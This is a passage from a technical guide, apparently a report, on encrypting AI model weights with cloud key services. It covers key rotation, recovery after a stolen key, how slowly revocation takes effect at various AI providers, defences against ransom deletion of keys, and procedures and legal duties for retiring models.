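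Yearly rotation also adds little protection during training, because a six-month run may save all its checkpoints under one key version. AWS lets customers choose a rotation period from 90 to 2,560 days (the default is 365), so a developer could divide the run's checkpoints among two or three versions. This would help only if someone stole one version and not the others.

AWS recommends against rotating keys in its KMS unless a regulation, contract or company policy requires it. In a 2024 blog post, AWS gives two reasons. First, the wrapping keys never leave the hardware security modules in plaintext, so they are unlikely to leak. Second, a key that encrypts too much data can start to reveal information about itself, but wrapping keys don't reach that point in practice. Because of the one-time keys described earlier, a wrapping key in AWS's KMS can safely handle more than 2⁵⁰ requests (about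 a quadrillion), far more than wrapping 100 data keys requires.

The claim about leaks depends on trusting AWS's hardware, which AWS has an interest in recommending. If the hardware failed to protect the keys, rotation would not help much, because the service keeps every old version of the key alongside the new one. An attacker who could extract the current version could probably extract the rest.

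Rotation is more useful for a wrapping key that exists outside such hardware. A company that imported its key into a cloud KMS may have the original on a backup drive, which an employee could copy. If the company re-wraps its data keys under a new wrapping key every year and erases the old wrapped copies, the key on a drive stolen in 2027 will not decrypt anything taken from storage in 2030. Adding a new key version without re-wrapping the data keys would not give this protection. Re-wrapping takes only ten seconds for 100 checkpoints.

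Many companies will rotate keys anyway. AWS lists about ten regulations and standards that recommend rotation, including the payment card industry's rules, and says that customers who rotate can show that they do instead of explaining why they chose not to. It also suggests rotating on demand to test automated procedures. But a company that has only added new key versions has not practised what it would need to do after a theft. Re-wrapping a few old checkpoints and then loading them would be a better test.

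### Recovering from a stolen key

Suppose an attacker has stolen the wrapping key *K*₁ itself. The right response depends on what else the attacker has.

If the attacker has only *K*₁, re-wrapping solves the problem. The owner:

1. adds *K*₂, so that new checkpoints no longer depend on the stolen key;
2. re-wraps the existing data keys under *K*₂;
3. erases every old wrapped copy, including those in backups;
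4. destroys *K*₁.

Step 3 is the one that keeps the attacker out. Destroying *K*₁ removes only the owner's copy, and the attacker's copy still works on any *W*₁ that is found later. Stopping after step 1 would protect future checkpoints but leave the existing 100 exposed to anyone who had *K*₁ and access to the storage.

If the attacker also has the wrapped data keys, they can calculate

*D*₁ = Unwrap(*K*₁, *W*₁)

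Re-wrapping no longer helps, because it leaves *D*₁ in use. The owner has to re-encrypt the files under new data keys and erase the old encrypted copies before the attacker can get them. The owner should cut off access to the storage first, then start with the final weights and the latest checkpoints. Many old checkpoints may not be worth saving, and deleting one is much quicker than re-encrypting it.

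A developer that limits how much data can leave its servers might well face this case, even though envelope encryption usually keeps the wrapped key beside the file. If each wrapped key takes up 200 bytes, an attacker could get all 100 out through RAND's 400 KB-an-hour connection in three minutes, but one 14 TB checkpoint would take about 4,000 years. The developer would have plenty of time to finish its 39 hours of re-encryption, as long as no copy of the files was anywhere less protected.

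If the attacker has the encrypted files as well, they can finish the job:

*P* = Decrypt(*D*₁, *C*₁)

The attacker already has everything the two calculations require. The owner can create *K*₂, *W*₂, *D*₂ and *C*₂, but the attacker doesn't need any of them, so the weights are as exposed as if the owner had never encrypted them.

| What the attacker has | Adding a version | Re-wrapping | Re-encryption |
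|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapping key | Protects new files only | Protects existing files | Also protects them, at much greater cost |
| Wrapping key and wrapped data keys | Protects new files only | No help | Protects existing files |
| Wrapping key, wrapped data keys and encrypted files | Protects new files only | No help | No help |

Barker and Barker point out that an attacker with an encryption key can also use it to encrypt false information. Someone with *K*₁ and permission to write to the storage could alter the weights, encrypt them with a new data key and wrap that key under *K*₁. A server would accept the result. If the owner then re-wrapped or re-encrypted everything without checking, the forged model would end up under the new key and look as trustworthy as the rest. The owner should compare each decrypted file with a hash or signature made before the theft, which the attacker could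 not have changed.

If the KMS is well protected, an attacker is more likely to steal a credential with permission to use the key than the key itself. Adding a key version doesn't stop this attacker because, according to AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys*, the service automatically picks the right version for each request, so anyone allowed to decrypt can use all of them. The owner has to withdraw the permission and then work out which data keys the attacker unwrapped, which the KMS log can help narrow down. If the log shows that the attacker unwrapped three of 100 data keys, and the attacker doesn't yet have the files they encrypt, the owner has to re-encrypt 42 TB, which takes 70 minutes at 10 GB per second.

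Sometimes only a data key leaks, perhaps from a server's memory. AWS warns that rotating the wrapping key will not reduce the harm. Re-encrypting the one affected checkpoint takes about 23 minutes.

Barker and Barker require organisations to write a recovery plan before they need one. It should cover who to notify, how to get new keys, where all the existing keys are, and how to check that every affected key has been replaced. For model files, the plan should also list every place where an old wrapped key might survive. They consider undetected theft the worst kind because nobody starts the recovery. The only defence is to limit in advance what each key can decrypt.

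### How cloud key services handle rotation

AWS KMS can automatically rotate symmetric keys that it generated. For imported symmetric keys, the customer has to supply the new key material and start the rotation. KMS offers neither kind of rotation for asymmetric keys or for keys in a customer's own key store, including external stores that hold keys outside AWS. Customers who want the most control over their keys therefore have to replace them by hand.

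Asymmetric keys are harder to rotate because copies of the public key may be in use outside the KMS. A training cluster that wraps data keys with a public key keeps using the old key until someone gives it the new one. With a symmetric key, the KMS does all the wrapping and can switch versions without updating other systems. Google Cloud doesn't rotate asymmetric keys automatically, but some services do. Anthropic has customers on Microsoft's Azure use an asymmetric (RSA) key and, according to its June 2026 documentation, supports Azure's automatic rotation policies.

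AWS also makes it difficult to delete an old version of a key. It keeps all the material it generated until the customer deletes the whole key. Customers can delete a single version of imported material, but the entire key then stops working. An owner who wants to delete *K*₁ has to re-wrap the data keys under a separate KMS key and then delete the old KMS key.

Google lets customers destroy individual key versions, so they can lose access to data that still depends on an old one. Google Cloud's *CMEK key rotation* describes how rotation affects each service. Firestore, a database, automatically re-wraps existing data keys after a rotation. Google's file storage doesn't, so a weight file stays under the version that was current when someone uploaded it. Some other services keep using the original version even for new data. Google charges for old versions until the customer destroys them,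 and an administrator trying to save money could easily destroy the only version that opens an archived model. Google warns customers to make sure a version is no longer in use before destroying it.

### What AI providers let customers change

At AI providers, a customer can usually add a new version to its key but not switch to a different one.

| Provider | After the customer adds a version | If the customer wants a different key |
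|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI (July 2026) | New data uses the new version and old data stays as it is | Not supported |
| Anthropic | Existing data stays readable | New workspace |
| OpenAI | Existing data stays readable | New project or workspace |

Fireworks AI states that it never re-encrypts existing data after a rotation. A customer who rotates its key and then destroys the old version would lose its older datasets and checkpoints. In July 2026 each account could register only one key, but Fireworks planned to let customers add another for new data while keeping the old one for existing data. This would still not involve re-wrapping, so customers would have to keep the old key for as long as they kept the old files.

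Anthropic's restriction affects conversations and files more than weights. Once a customer attaches a key to a workspace, they can't remove or replace it, which was still true in Anthropic's late-November documentation. In the June version, Anthropic tells customers who want a different key to create a new workspace and migrate their data. This is a reasonable way to recover from a theft, since it rewrites the data under new keys, but the customer has to do the migration, and do it while the old key still works.

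OpenAI's customers can accidentally lose access to their existing fine-tuned models when they replace a key on AWS. A customer can give an AWS key an alias, a name that an administrator can later point at another key. AWS suggests changing the alias as one way to replace a key it can't rotate. OpenAI's *EKM KMS key lifecycle* warns that this amounts to a revocation. OpenAI's requests to unwrap old data keys would go to the new key, which can't unwrap them. Pointing the alias back should presumably restore access if the old key still exists. But OpenAI tells customers to archive a project after a revocation and start a new one, because it won't attach a different key to the old project.

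The safest fix is to refuse key aliases. Anthropic rejects them from customers who use its platform through AWS, and Amazon's S3 command for re-wrapping also requires the key's full identifier.

None of these three providers describes a way for customers to order re-wrapping under a separate key. If someone steals a customer's wrapping key, the customer may have to delete its files at the provider and upload them again, or retrain the model if the customer has no copy.

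### New keys for a successor model

When a developer replaces a model, it should create a separate wrapping key for the successor rather than reuse the old key or add a new version to it. Over the years, a developer tends to give training jobs, evaluation teams, servers and outside partners permission to use a model's key. If the successor uses the same key, all of them can decrypt the successor too, including any that someone forgot to remove. Adding a new version doesn't prevent this on AWS, because permission to use a key covers every version of it. A separate key starts without those permissions, so the developer has to decide who needs access.

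Sharing a key also causes problems if the developer wants to destroy the old model's key after a few years but run the successor for much longer. AWS doesn't let it delete only the old version of a shared key, and deleting the whole key would make both models unreadable. The developer would first have to re-wrap all the successor's data keys under another key, a step it could have avoided by giving the successor its own key from the start. If someone steals the shared key, the developer also has to investigate and repair the files of two models, one of which is probably more capable and more dangerous if stolen.

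In 2024, AWS capped the price of a rotated key at $3 a month. A developer with one key for each of 50 models would pay at most $150 a month, although it would also have to track 50 keys and protect them from loss. It should name each key after a specific model, because if an alias such as "flagship" moves to the successor's key, programs that use the alias will no longer be able to open the old model.

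The new model may still need the old one's files, for instance if training continues from an earlier checkpoint. The developer can give the training cluster temporary permission to decrypt that checkpoint with the old key, and withdraw the permission once the checkpoint is loaded. The cluster can encrypt everything it produces with the new key.

Customers should do the same when they fine-tune a successor, if the provider allows it. On Bedrock they can name a different key for each job. Fireworks allowed only one registered key per account in July 2026, so a customer there would have needed a second account.

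## Revoking access to a key

An owner might revoke access to a key because a password has leaked or a contract with an AI provider has ended. After that, the KMS no longer unwraps data keys for whoever has lost permission. Programs that already have a data key or the decrypted weights can keep running, sometimes for days.

### Four ways to cut off access

On AWS, a key's owner can revoke a grant, change the key policy, disable the key or schedule its deletion. The first three differ mainly in how many users they shut out, and the owner can undo them at any time. The owner can cancel a scheduled deletion only before a deadline.

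Revoking a grant withdraws a single permission. The hospital in the earlier example could revoke Bedrock's primary grant without affecting anything else that uses the key. The hospital should also look for secondary grants, since a job in progress has its own. AWS's *Retiring and revoking grants* explains that an administrator revokes a grant to deny a permission, whereas the grant's holder normally retires it once the work is done. Both actions delete the grant, so restoring access requires a new one.

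Some providers get access through the key policy instead. To cut off Anthropic or Fireworks AI, a customer with an AWS key removes the provider's statement from the policy, and can put it back later. If a service also has a grant, the customer has to explicitly deny it access in the policy.

Disabling the key shuts out everyone, including the owner's servers. AWS's *Enable and disable keys* calls this temporary and easily undone, and recommends it as a safe alternative to deletion.

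According to Google Cloud's *Cloud KMS resource consistency*, permission changes take effect within seconds, but a disabled key version typically keeps working for up to a minute, and in exceptional cases for several hours. In an emergency, the owner should both remove the user's permission and disable the key version. Re-enabling a version takes effect instantly.

Scheduling a key for deletion blocks its use, as disabling does, but also starts a countdown to permanent destruction. An owner who only wants to revoke access gains nothing from the countdown and may forget to stop it. AWS lets the owner choose the length of the countdown for each deletion. Google Cloud's *Key version states* says that an owner can choose it only when creating the key, and Microsoft allows the choice only when the owner creates the key vault, the container that holds the keys.

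| Service | Waiting period | Default | How to recover the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 7–30 days | 30 days | Cancel the deletion |
| Google Cloud | 1–120 days | 30 days | Restore the key version, then enable it |
| Microsoft Azure | 7–90 days | 90 days | Recover the deleted key |

AWS may delete a key up to 24 hours after the waiting period chosen by the owner ends. Google Cloud allows keys that accept only imported material to have no waiting period. On Azure, someone with the right permission can end the wait early by "purging" the deleted key, unless the customer has turned on purge protection. Purge protection is off by default, but Microsoft requires it for customer-managed keys in Foundry.

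### What happens at each AI provider

When a customer revokes its key at Fireworks AI, new fine-tuning jobs fail immediately. Jobs already running fail once their cached data key expires, after about five minutes. The final weights stay readable.

OpenAI tells customers to wait one hour for its cached keys to expire. After that, customers can no longer use their earlier fine-tuned models, download old batch files or refer to stored responses. OpenAI doesn't say whether it unloads a fine-tuned model from its servers or only refuses requests for it. If it only refuses requests, the weights could stay in memory longer than an hour.

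Anthropic also says that it loses the ability to decrypt a customer's data within about an hour of the customer disabling a key. According to its June 2026 documentation, the hour is the lifetime of its cache, and requests already in progress may still succeed. Disabling a key mostly affects customers' conversations and files.

Microsoft's documentation for Azure OpenAI, from about 2024, describes a much longer exception. If a customer revokes access to an active key while customer-managed encryption is still on, the customer can't download training data, fine-tune new models or deploy fine-tuned ones. But models already deployed "will continue to operate and serve traffic until those deployments are deleted". A customer who wants to stop a model therefore has to delete its deployments as well as revoke the key. The newer Foundry instructions say that data stays inaccessible until the customer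 restores the key, but they don't mention models already deployed.

Azure customers can revoke Microsoft's access only while encryption with customer-managed keys is switched on. If a customer switches it off, Microsoft encrypts the resource with its own keys and keeps its access, which the customer can no longer revoke.

AWS doesn't say how soon revocation stops a Bedrock model that is already running, and the timing may depend on how access is revoked. If every call repeats Bedrock's check that the caller's role can decrypt, disabling the key would block callers even while the weights were still in memory. Revoking only Bedrock's grant would leave the callers' own permissions intact, so they would still pass the check.

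| Provider | Stated delay | What the customer can no longer do | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI (July 2026) | About 5 minutes for running jobs, none for new ones | Train on the encrypted data or resume from checkpoints | Use of the final weights |
| OpenAI | 1 hour | Use earlier fine-tuned models and stored files | Not specified |
| Anthropic | About 1 hour | Read protected conversations and files | Requests already in progress |
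| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI (about 2024) | Not specified | Download data, fine-tune or deploy | Models already deployed |
| AWS, Bedrock | Not specified | Use the custom model | Not specified |

A provider could close the gap by restarting its servers whenever a customer revokes a key, so that they have to request the key again. CockroachDB Cloud, a hosted database, does this, according to Cockroach Labs' *Customer-Managed Encryption Keys (CMEK) Overview*. For fine-tuned models, a provider would only need to unload the customer's adapter, leaving other customers' models running.

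The providers are less clear about whether a customer can restore access after revoking it. Fireworks AI says that access resumes when the customer restores permission, but the same page also says that disabling the key makes the data permanently unrecoverable. In June 2026, Anthropic also described disabling a key as permanent, whereas its November documentation says that data is unrecoverable only if the key is deleted. Cryptographically, restoring permission should work as long as the wrapping key, the wrapped data keys and the files still exist. But the provider's software may not recover properly, so customers should test restoring access before relying on it.

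### How long access can last

Three delays determine how long someone can keep using a model after its owner revokes the key. Let *p* be the time the change takes to spread through the KMS, *c* the longest time a program may cache a data key, and *L* the longest time a server runs before it has to load the weights again. Access then ends after at most

*T* = *p* + *c* + *L*

The delays add up because each can begin just before the previous one ends. Suppose a company restarts its model servers every week, caches data keys for an hour, and revokes access at noon on Monday.

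1. At 12:05, one part of the KMS has not yet received the change and unwraps the data key for the last time.
2. The company's loading software can use its cached copy of that key until 13:05.
3. A server restarts just before 13:05, loads the weights with the cached key, and runs until just before 13:05 the following Monday.

So *T* is 7 days, 1 hour and 5 minutes, and the weekly restart accounts for more than 99% of it. The servers already running at noon will run for another three and a half days on average. If the company spreads its restarts evenly over the week, about half the servers will still be answering requests on Thursday night.

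The five minutes for *p* are a planning figure. Grant changes usually take less than five minutes to spread, according to AWS's older command reference for *revoke-grant*. AWS now says they typically take less than a few seconds but sometimes several minutes. Neither figure is a guaranteed maximum. On Google Cloud, an owner who relied only on disabling the key might have to allow several hours.

| Case | *p* | *c* | *L* | Longest remaining access |
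|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks job, with a key on AWS | 5 min | 5 min | None, since the job fails | 10 min |
| Servers restarted daily | 5 min | 1 hour | 1 day | 1 day, 1 hour, 5 min |
| Servers restarted weekly | 5 min | 1 hour | 7 days | 7 days, 1 hour, 5 min |
| Azure OpenAI model already deployed | 5 min (assumed) | Not specified | Until the customer deletes the deployment | No fixed limit |

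A company that controls its own servers can end access immediately by stopping them all, instead of waiting a week. It shouldn't let them restart until *p* + *c* has passed. If they restart after ten minutes, they could load the weights with the cached key and run for another week.

A customer of an AI provider usually can't stop the servers, so it needs the provider to commit to a maximum for *L*. A promise that cached keys expire within an hour limits only *c*.

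AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* describes the same effect with an encrypted disk. When a server attaches the disk, the hardware gets the disk's data key and keeps it until the server detaches the disk. Disabling the wrapping key during that time doesn't immediately affect the server or the disk. The next attempt to attach the disk fails, but that could be months later.

### What revocation can't recall

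The bound applies only to programs that follow the rules. If an engineer copied the decrypted weights to a laptop before losing permission, the copy will work indefinitely, because running it doesn't involve the KMS.

Someone who saved only the data key still needs the encrypted file. But if one data key encrypts all of the model's checkpoints, it would also decrypt those saved after the revocation.

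### Testing that it worked

A test of revocation should start with a request that succeeds before access is revoked, because otherwise a later failure may have some other cause. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a validation call for this purpose. The call described in Anthropic's *Configure AWS KMS for CMEK* makes Anthropic encrypt and decrypt data with the customer's key. Even without a revocation, this call can fail if the workspace label is mistyped or the key is in the wrong region.

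For a fine-tuned model at OpenAI, the whole test could go like this:

1. The customer sends a prompt to the fine-tuned model and runs the validation call. Both should succeed.
2. It revokes OpenAI's permission to use the key and notes the time.
3. It runs the validation call again. OpenAI says that this shows at once whether it has processed the revocation, even though the revocation may take up to an hour to have its full effect. The call requires an administrator's credential and the identifier that OpenAI has assigned to the key.
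4. After at least an hour and five minutes, it sends another prompt to the fine-tuned model and tries to download an old batch file. Both should fail.
5. It checks its KMS log. There should be refused requests from OpenAI after the revocation and no successful ones.

Step 4 is essential because neither the validation call nor the log shows whether weights are already in memory. A server that loaded a model last week can answer prompts without contacting the KMS.

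Anthropic warns that each time a customer checks its key in Anthropic's settings, the check adds four "access denied" errors to the AWS log, even if everything is working. A few refusals therefore don't prove that a revocation has worked. Nor does a lack of successful requests, because it's possible that nobody tried to open anything. The best evidence is a refusal in the log that matches a deliberate attempt to open an old file.

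OpenAI recommends testing revocation only in a sandbox, a separate environment without real data, because it says revoking access in a production workspace makes the existing data permanently inaccessible. A customer could set up a spare project with its own key and a small fine-tuned model. After revoking access to the key, it should restore the permission and check whether the model works again, to learn whether an accidental revocation would cause a brief outage or a permanent loss.

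### Accidental revocation

Several routine events can interrupt access to a key, which has the same effect as revoking it on purpose. Imported key material may reach an expiry date set years earlier. AWS notes that closing an AWS account makes its keys inaccessible. On Azure, the service reaches the key through an automatically created identity. Microsoft warns that this identity doesn't move when a company transfers the subscription to another directory, for example after a merger.

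The length of the cache determines how long an interruption a provider can tolerate. Fireworks AI says that running jobs fail if the customer's KMS is unreachable for longer than its cache lasts, about five minutes. OpenAI's one-hour cache lets it continue through a longer outage, at least for data whose keys it already has in memory. A customer can't have both a fast cut-off and a long tolerance for outages, because the provider's software can't distinguish a failed KMS from one the customer has deliberately disconnected.

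Longer delays make mistakes harder to notice. Suppose a developer loads a model onto its servers in January and runs it without a restart until June. In March, an administrator looking for unused keys sees that nobody has used the model's key for two months and schedules its deletion. The 30-day waiting period passes without a failed request, since the servers don't need the key again until they restart. When they restart in June, nobody can decrypt the weights.

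AWS has made such a clean-up easier by adding a "last used" date for each key. Its 2026 announcement warns against relying on this date alone because a disk, for example, can stay attached for months or years without any call to the KMS. In most regions, AWS began recording these dates only on 23 April 2026, so no key there will have a full year of history until April 2027.

A waiting period before a key is destroyed protects a model only if someone tries to use the key before the period ends. If servers restart weekly, a 30-day period is long enough to discover that the key is still needed, but a 7-day period would leave almost no time to react. For an archived model that someone opens once a year, even Google's maximum of 120 days is too short. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* recommends disabling a key version before scheduling its destruction, and leaving it disabled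 until every process that might need it has run. If one of those processes is quarterly, this means waiting for its next run. Google cautions that even these checks can't guarantee that nobody needs the key.

A training cluster that wraps its data keys with a public key can keep doing so after an administrator schedules the private key for deletion. The cluster gets no error, and AWS's alarms can't detect the use of a public key outside AWS KMS. The cluster could save a month of checkpoints that nobody can decrypt once the private key is deleted.

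When a key becomes unavailable by accident, the operator should first cancel any planned restarts. Servers that have already loaded the weights can keep serving customers while administrators restore access. If the key is permanently lost, those servers may hold the last readable copy of the model, and restarting them would destroy it.

### Sabotage and ransom

An attacker who gains control of a company's keys can do harm without stealing its models, by scheduling the keys' deletion and demanding payment to cancel it. On AWS, they would presumably choose the minimum waiting period of 7 days, which is how long the company would have to regain control of its account. An insider could do the same. Microsoft's *Manage your customer-managed encryption key*, written for its business software, says companies must be able to trust staff with administrative access.

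Purge protection is the strongest defence against permanent deletion on Azure. Once a customer turns it on, nobody, including Microsoft, can switch it off or get around it, according to Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection*. When Microsoft introduced customer-managed keys for its storage service, it required customers to enable this protection, citing ransomware as a reason. An attacker can still cause an outage by deleting a key, but the owner can recover the key throughout the waiting period.

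None of these waiting periods helps if the attacker targets the wrapped data keys instead of the wrapping key. An attacker who can decrypt with the wrapping key and write to the storage could re-wrap all the data keys under their own key and erase the originals. For the 100 checkpoints in the earlier example, this would take about ten seconds, and the company would lose access to 1.4 PB of files. To defend against this, the company can keep a copy of the wrapped data keys somewhere that its storage administrators can't change. At 200 bytes per key, the copy would take up only 20 KB. When the company later wants to make a model unreadable, it must account for that copy too.

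### Safeguards

The owner has to be able to revoke access quickly without making it easy for anyone to destroy a key. As suggested earlier, one security engineer should be able to suspend access alone, while deletion should need a second person's approval. The cloud services allow owners to enforce some further limits:

- **A minimum waiting period.** AWS lets a company add a condition to its policies that rejects short waiting periods, so an attacker can't simply choose 7 days. On Google Cloud, a company can set a minimum for all its keys, and can also require administrators to disable a key version before destroying it.
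- **An alarm when someone schedules a deletion.** AWS and Google both support this. AWS can also raise an alarm when someone tries to use a key that is awaiting deletion, but running servers won't trigger it.
- **A backup of imported key material.** If someone deletes the material from an AWS key, the owner can import it again. This doesn't work if the whole KMS key is gone, because AWS ties each symmetric ciphertext to the particular KMS key that produced it. Even a new KMS key with identical material can't decrypt the old data keys.
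- **A second wrapping key.** If the owner keeps it in a separate account, losing one account isn't fatal.

AWS's new usage records also allow a policy that protects recently used keys, but AWS's sample policy doesn't suit model weights well. It forbids everyone to disable or delete a key used in the past 365 days. If someone stole a password that gave access to a model in regular use, the security team couldn't disable the model's key without first editing the policy. The key to an archived model would lose its protection after a year without use, even though it may be the only way to read the weights. A developer could improve the policy by applying it only to deletion, and by forbidding the deletion of archive keys however long they have gone unused.

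## Deciding what happens to files and keys when a model is retired

When a provider stops serving a model, the model's files stay in storage and its keys can still decrypt them, so somebody has to decide what happens to each file and key. The seven-step procedure below leaves the irreversible steps until late.

| Step | Who does it | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List every file and key | Training and infrastructure teams | Model owner |
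| 2. Find what depends on them | Model owner | Heads of the teams that use the model |
| 3. Decide whether to keep or delete each item | Model owner | Legal and security teams, and the customer for its own files |
| 4. Stop serving the model | Operations team | Model owner |
| 5. Remove permission to decrypt from servers and jobs | Key administrator | A security engineer |
| 6. Move or destroy the keys | Key administrator | Two people from different teams, and the legal team |
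| 7. Record the result | Audit team | Model owner and head of security |

The model owner is the person responsible for the model throughout its life. Microsoft advises customers to name an owner for every application that runs on its models, and to track retirement dates. A provider also needs an owner for each of its own models, since the people who trained a model may have moved to other projects by the time it is retired.

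One security engineer can withdraw access in step 5, but destroying a key in step 6 needs more people. RAND's level 3 calls for several parties to authorise sensitive interactions with weights, which surely include destroying the only key to them. The legal team approves both step 3 and step 6 because a lawsuit may be filed between the two steps.

Step 4 has to come before step 5. If an administrator removed the permissions first, each server would lose the model when it next restarted, and customers would see this as an outage.

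### Finding every copy

The inventory comes first because the later decisions apply only to files on it. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways attackers could obtain weights. Some are deliberate, such as backups or a research team's local copies, but the security team doesn't know about them or hasn't protected them properly. Others survive by accident. RAND's examples are checkpoints and other files left over from training, and a copy a researcher meant to keep only briefly.

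RAND's evidence comes from incidents involving other kinds of data. A thief stole a laptop onto which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee had copied the personal records of 17.5 million people. Attackers got into Uber's user data through backups in a less secure system. Several companies threw away hard drives without properly destroying the data on them. Weight files are much larger, so they are harder to steal unnoticed, but people copy them for the same reasons.

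When a company destroys a retired model's wrapping key, any forgotten copy encrypted under that key becomes unreadable, and it may have been the only good copy of something the company wanted. A forgotten plaintext copy still works, so anyone with access to an old research cluster can still run a model that the company believes it has deleted.

Searching storage for the model's name will miss many copies. Several other searches help:

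- Compare the training log with what is in storage. At MLCommons' estimate of 155 checkpoints a day, a 90-day run saves 13,950. If the developer has 100 left, its deletion records should account for the other 13,850.
- Use the KMS log to list every account that has ever unwrapped one of the model's data keys, and ask each account's owner where the decrypted weights went.
- Look for files of the right size, including smaller versions such as a 500 GB, 4-bit copy of the 2 TB model. Searching by hash finds only identical files, so it misses these versions and any copy that someone encrypted under a different data key.
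- Ask evaluation teams, outside testers and cloud partners what they received.

The search has to cover keys as well. According to RAND, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 TB of data in 2023, including backups of employees' workstations that contained passwords and keys. A wrapping key that someone exported years ago could be in a similar backup. RAND's interviewees also described "break glass" access, which lets a few people in operations or legal departments reach all the relevant keys in an emergency. Those permissions belong on the list because the retiring model's name may not appear in them.

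The inventory should list each file's location, size and hash, the wrapping key that protects its data key, who can read the file, and which customer it belongs to, if any. Compiling it is much easier if the developer has followed RAND's advice for level 2 and kept all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems from the start.

### What else stops working

Fine-tuned models are the most important dependency. If the provider withdraws version 1, a customer can't count on its adapter working with version 2. The adapter won't load if the two versions' weight matrices have different shapes. Even if the shapes match and the adapter loads, it was trained to correct version 1's weights, so the result could be worse than version 2 alone.

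The adapter is then unusable. To get an equivalent model, the customer has to fine-tune version 2 on the original training data. A provider or customer that deletes old datasets as soon as a retirement is announced may therefore delete the data needed to replace the adapter.

Shared wrapping keys also create dependencies, because nobody can destroy one for a single model alone. This can easily happen on Azure, where the instructions from about 2024 have a customer choose one key for a whole Azure OpenAI resource, so the same key protects all the training files and fine-tuned models there. Deleting the key to get rid of one old model would make the others unreadable as well. The right way to remove a single file, fine-tuned model or deployment is with the separate delete commands Microsoft provides.

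Retirement dates can also differ by region. On Amazon's Bedrock, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku reached end of life in the main US regions on 10 September 2026, but AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives 27 November for the Canadian region. If the regions had shared a wrapping key and someone had destroyed it on the earlier date, Canadian servers would have failed at their next restart, up to 11 weeks early.

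Anyone who automates these checks can misread the status labels. Microsoft's documentation calls a model "Deprecated" while existing customers can still use it. The API calls this stage "Deprecating" and uses "Deprecated" for a model that has been shut down. A script that waits for the API to return "Deprecated" before warning users would warn them too late.

### What providers do with fine-tuned models

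OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models on the same day as their base model. It promises at least six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster schedule. But on 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice that GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, and it gave no reason for the shorter period.

OpenAI has already closed its self-service fine-tuning platform to new customers and to those who weren't using their fine-tuned models, and from 6 January 2027 no customer will be able to start a new job there. Customers with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 therefore can't use the platform to train a replacement in the last eight days before their model is shut down. OpenAI recommends a newer general model instead, and says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown.

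Microsoft retires fine-tuned models later than their base models. Under its June 2026 schedule, the GPT-4.1 base model was due to retire on 14 October 2026, but fine-tuned versions would run until 14 October 2027, nine months after OpenAI's own shutdown. Existing customers can also keep training new versions until at least April 2027. Once a fine-tuned model reaches its retirement date, requests to it return errors. davevoutila (2026), in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, says that hundreds of customers use fine-tuned versions of those two models, which helps explain why Microsoft extended their training period.

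Bedrock restricts custom models once their base model enters its "Legacy" period. Customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs or reserve new capacity, but they can keep using existing deployments and create new pay-per-use ones. For models launched since 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets this period at six months or 45 days, depending on the model. A customer with the shorter period would have 45 days to choose a new base model, fine-tune it and test the result. Customers may also lose access after 15 days without use, which could affect a company that runs its custom model only for month-end reports.

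After the end date, requests to the base model fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the model's developer. AWS tells customers to move custom models before then, which implies that those stop working too.

| Provider | Fine-tuned models after the base retires | Files and keys |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stop the same day, unless the customer arranges dedicated capacity | Not specified |
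| Microsoft, Azure | Run for about another year | The customer can delete its files and models |
| AWS, Bedrock | Apparently stop, unless there is a private arrangement | The custom model's main grant ends when the customer deletes the model |

For all three, a base model may still be running for someone after its official retirement, so its weights and wrapping key have to stay in use. A provider that destroyed the key on the published retirement date could break a service it had promised to continue.

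None of the three says when it deletes a stranded adapter. Bedrock's primary grant ends when the customer deletes the custom model, and AWS doesn't mention the base model's end date as another trigger. A customer who stops using a stranded model without deleting it may therefore leave AWS with indefinite permission to decrypt it. The customer should delete the model and then check that the grant has gone. Deleting the model doesn't delete the key, which the customer may need for other files.

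### Duties to keep and duties to delete

The law can require a provider to keep a file or to delete it, and sometimes appears to require both. Much of the confusion comes from treating weights, data and documents as a single thing called "the model". Most of these duties cover data or documents, and only some extend to weights.

| Duty | Requires | Weights | Training data and logs | Documentation |
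|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litigation hold | Keeping | If relevant to the case | If relevant | If relevant |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Keeping | No | System logs, at least six months | Ten years |
| Deletion clause in a contract | Deleting | Only if the clause covers fine-tuned weights | The customer's data | Depends on the clause |
| Erasure under EU privacy law | Deleting | Disputed | Personal data | Personal data in it |
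| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) deletion order | Deleting | Yes, if made from the data in question | The data that the order names | No |

A litigation hold requires a company to preserve possible evidence. In US federal courts, this duty begins when the company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, even without a court order. The duty can cover model weights. For example, if a publisher claims that a model reproduces its articles, the model may be the best evidence.

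The best-known legal hold in the field covered the text that models produced, not their weights. In May 2025, the judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise have deleted, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). Willison, in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, pointed out that this included answers to paying business customers, so the order overrode OpenAI's policy of keeping those answers for only 30 days.

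OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, according to its *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to preserve data it already held, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The end of a hold therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a provider can delete everything the hold covered. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the news organisations have since asked the judge to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs. Whether or not such an accusation is fair, a provider will want proof of exactly what it deleted, when and why.

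In its original complaint, the *Times* also asked for models trained on its articles to be destroyed. So a lawsuit can require a company to preserve evidence for years and, if the company loses, to destroy some of it.

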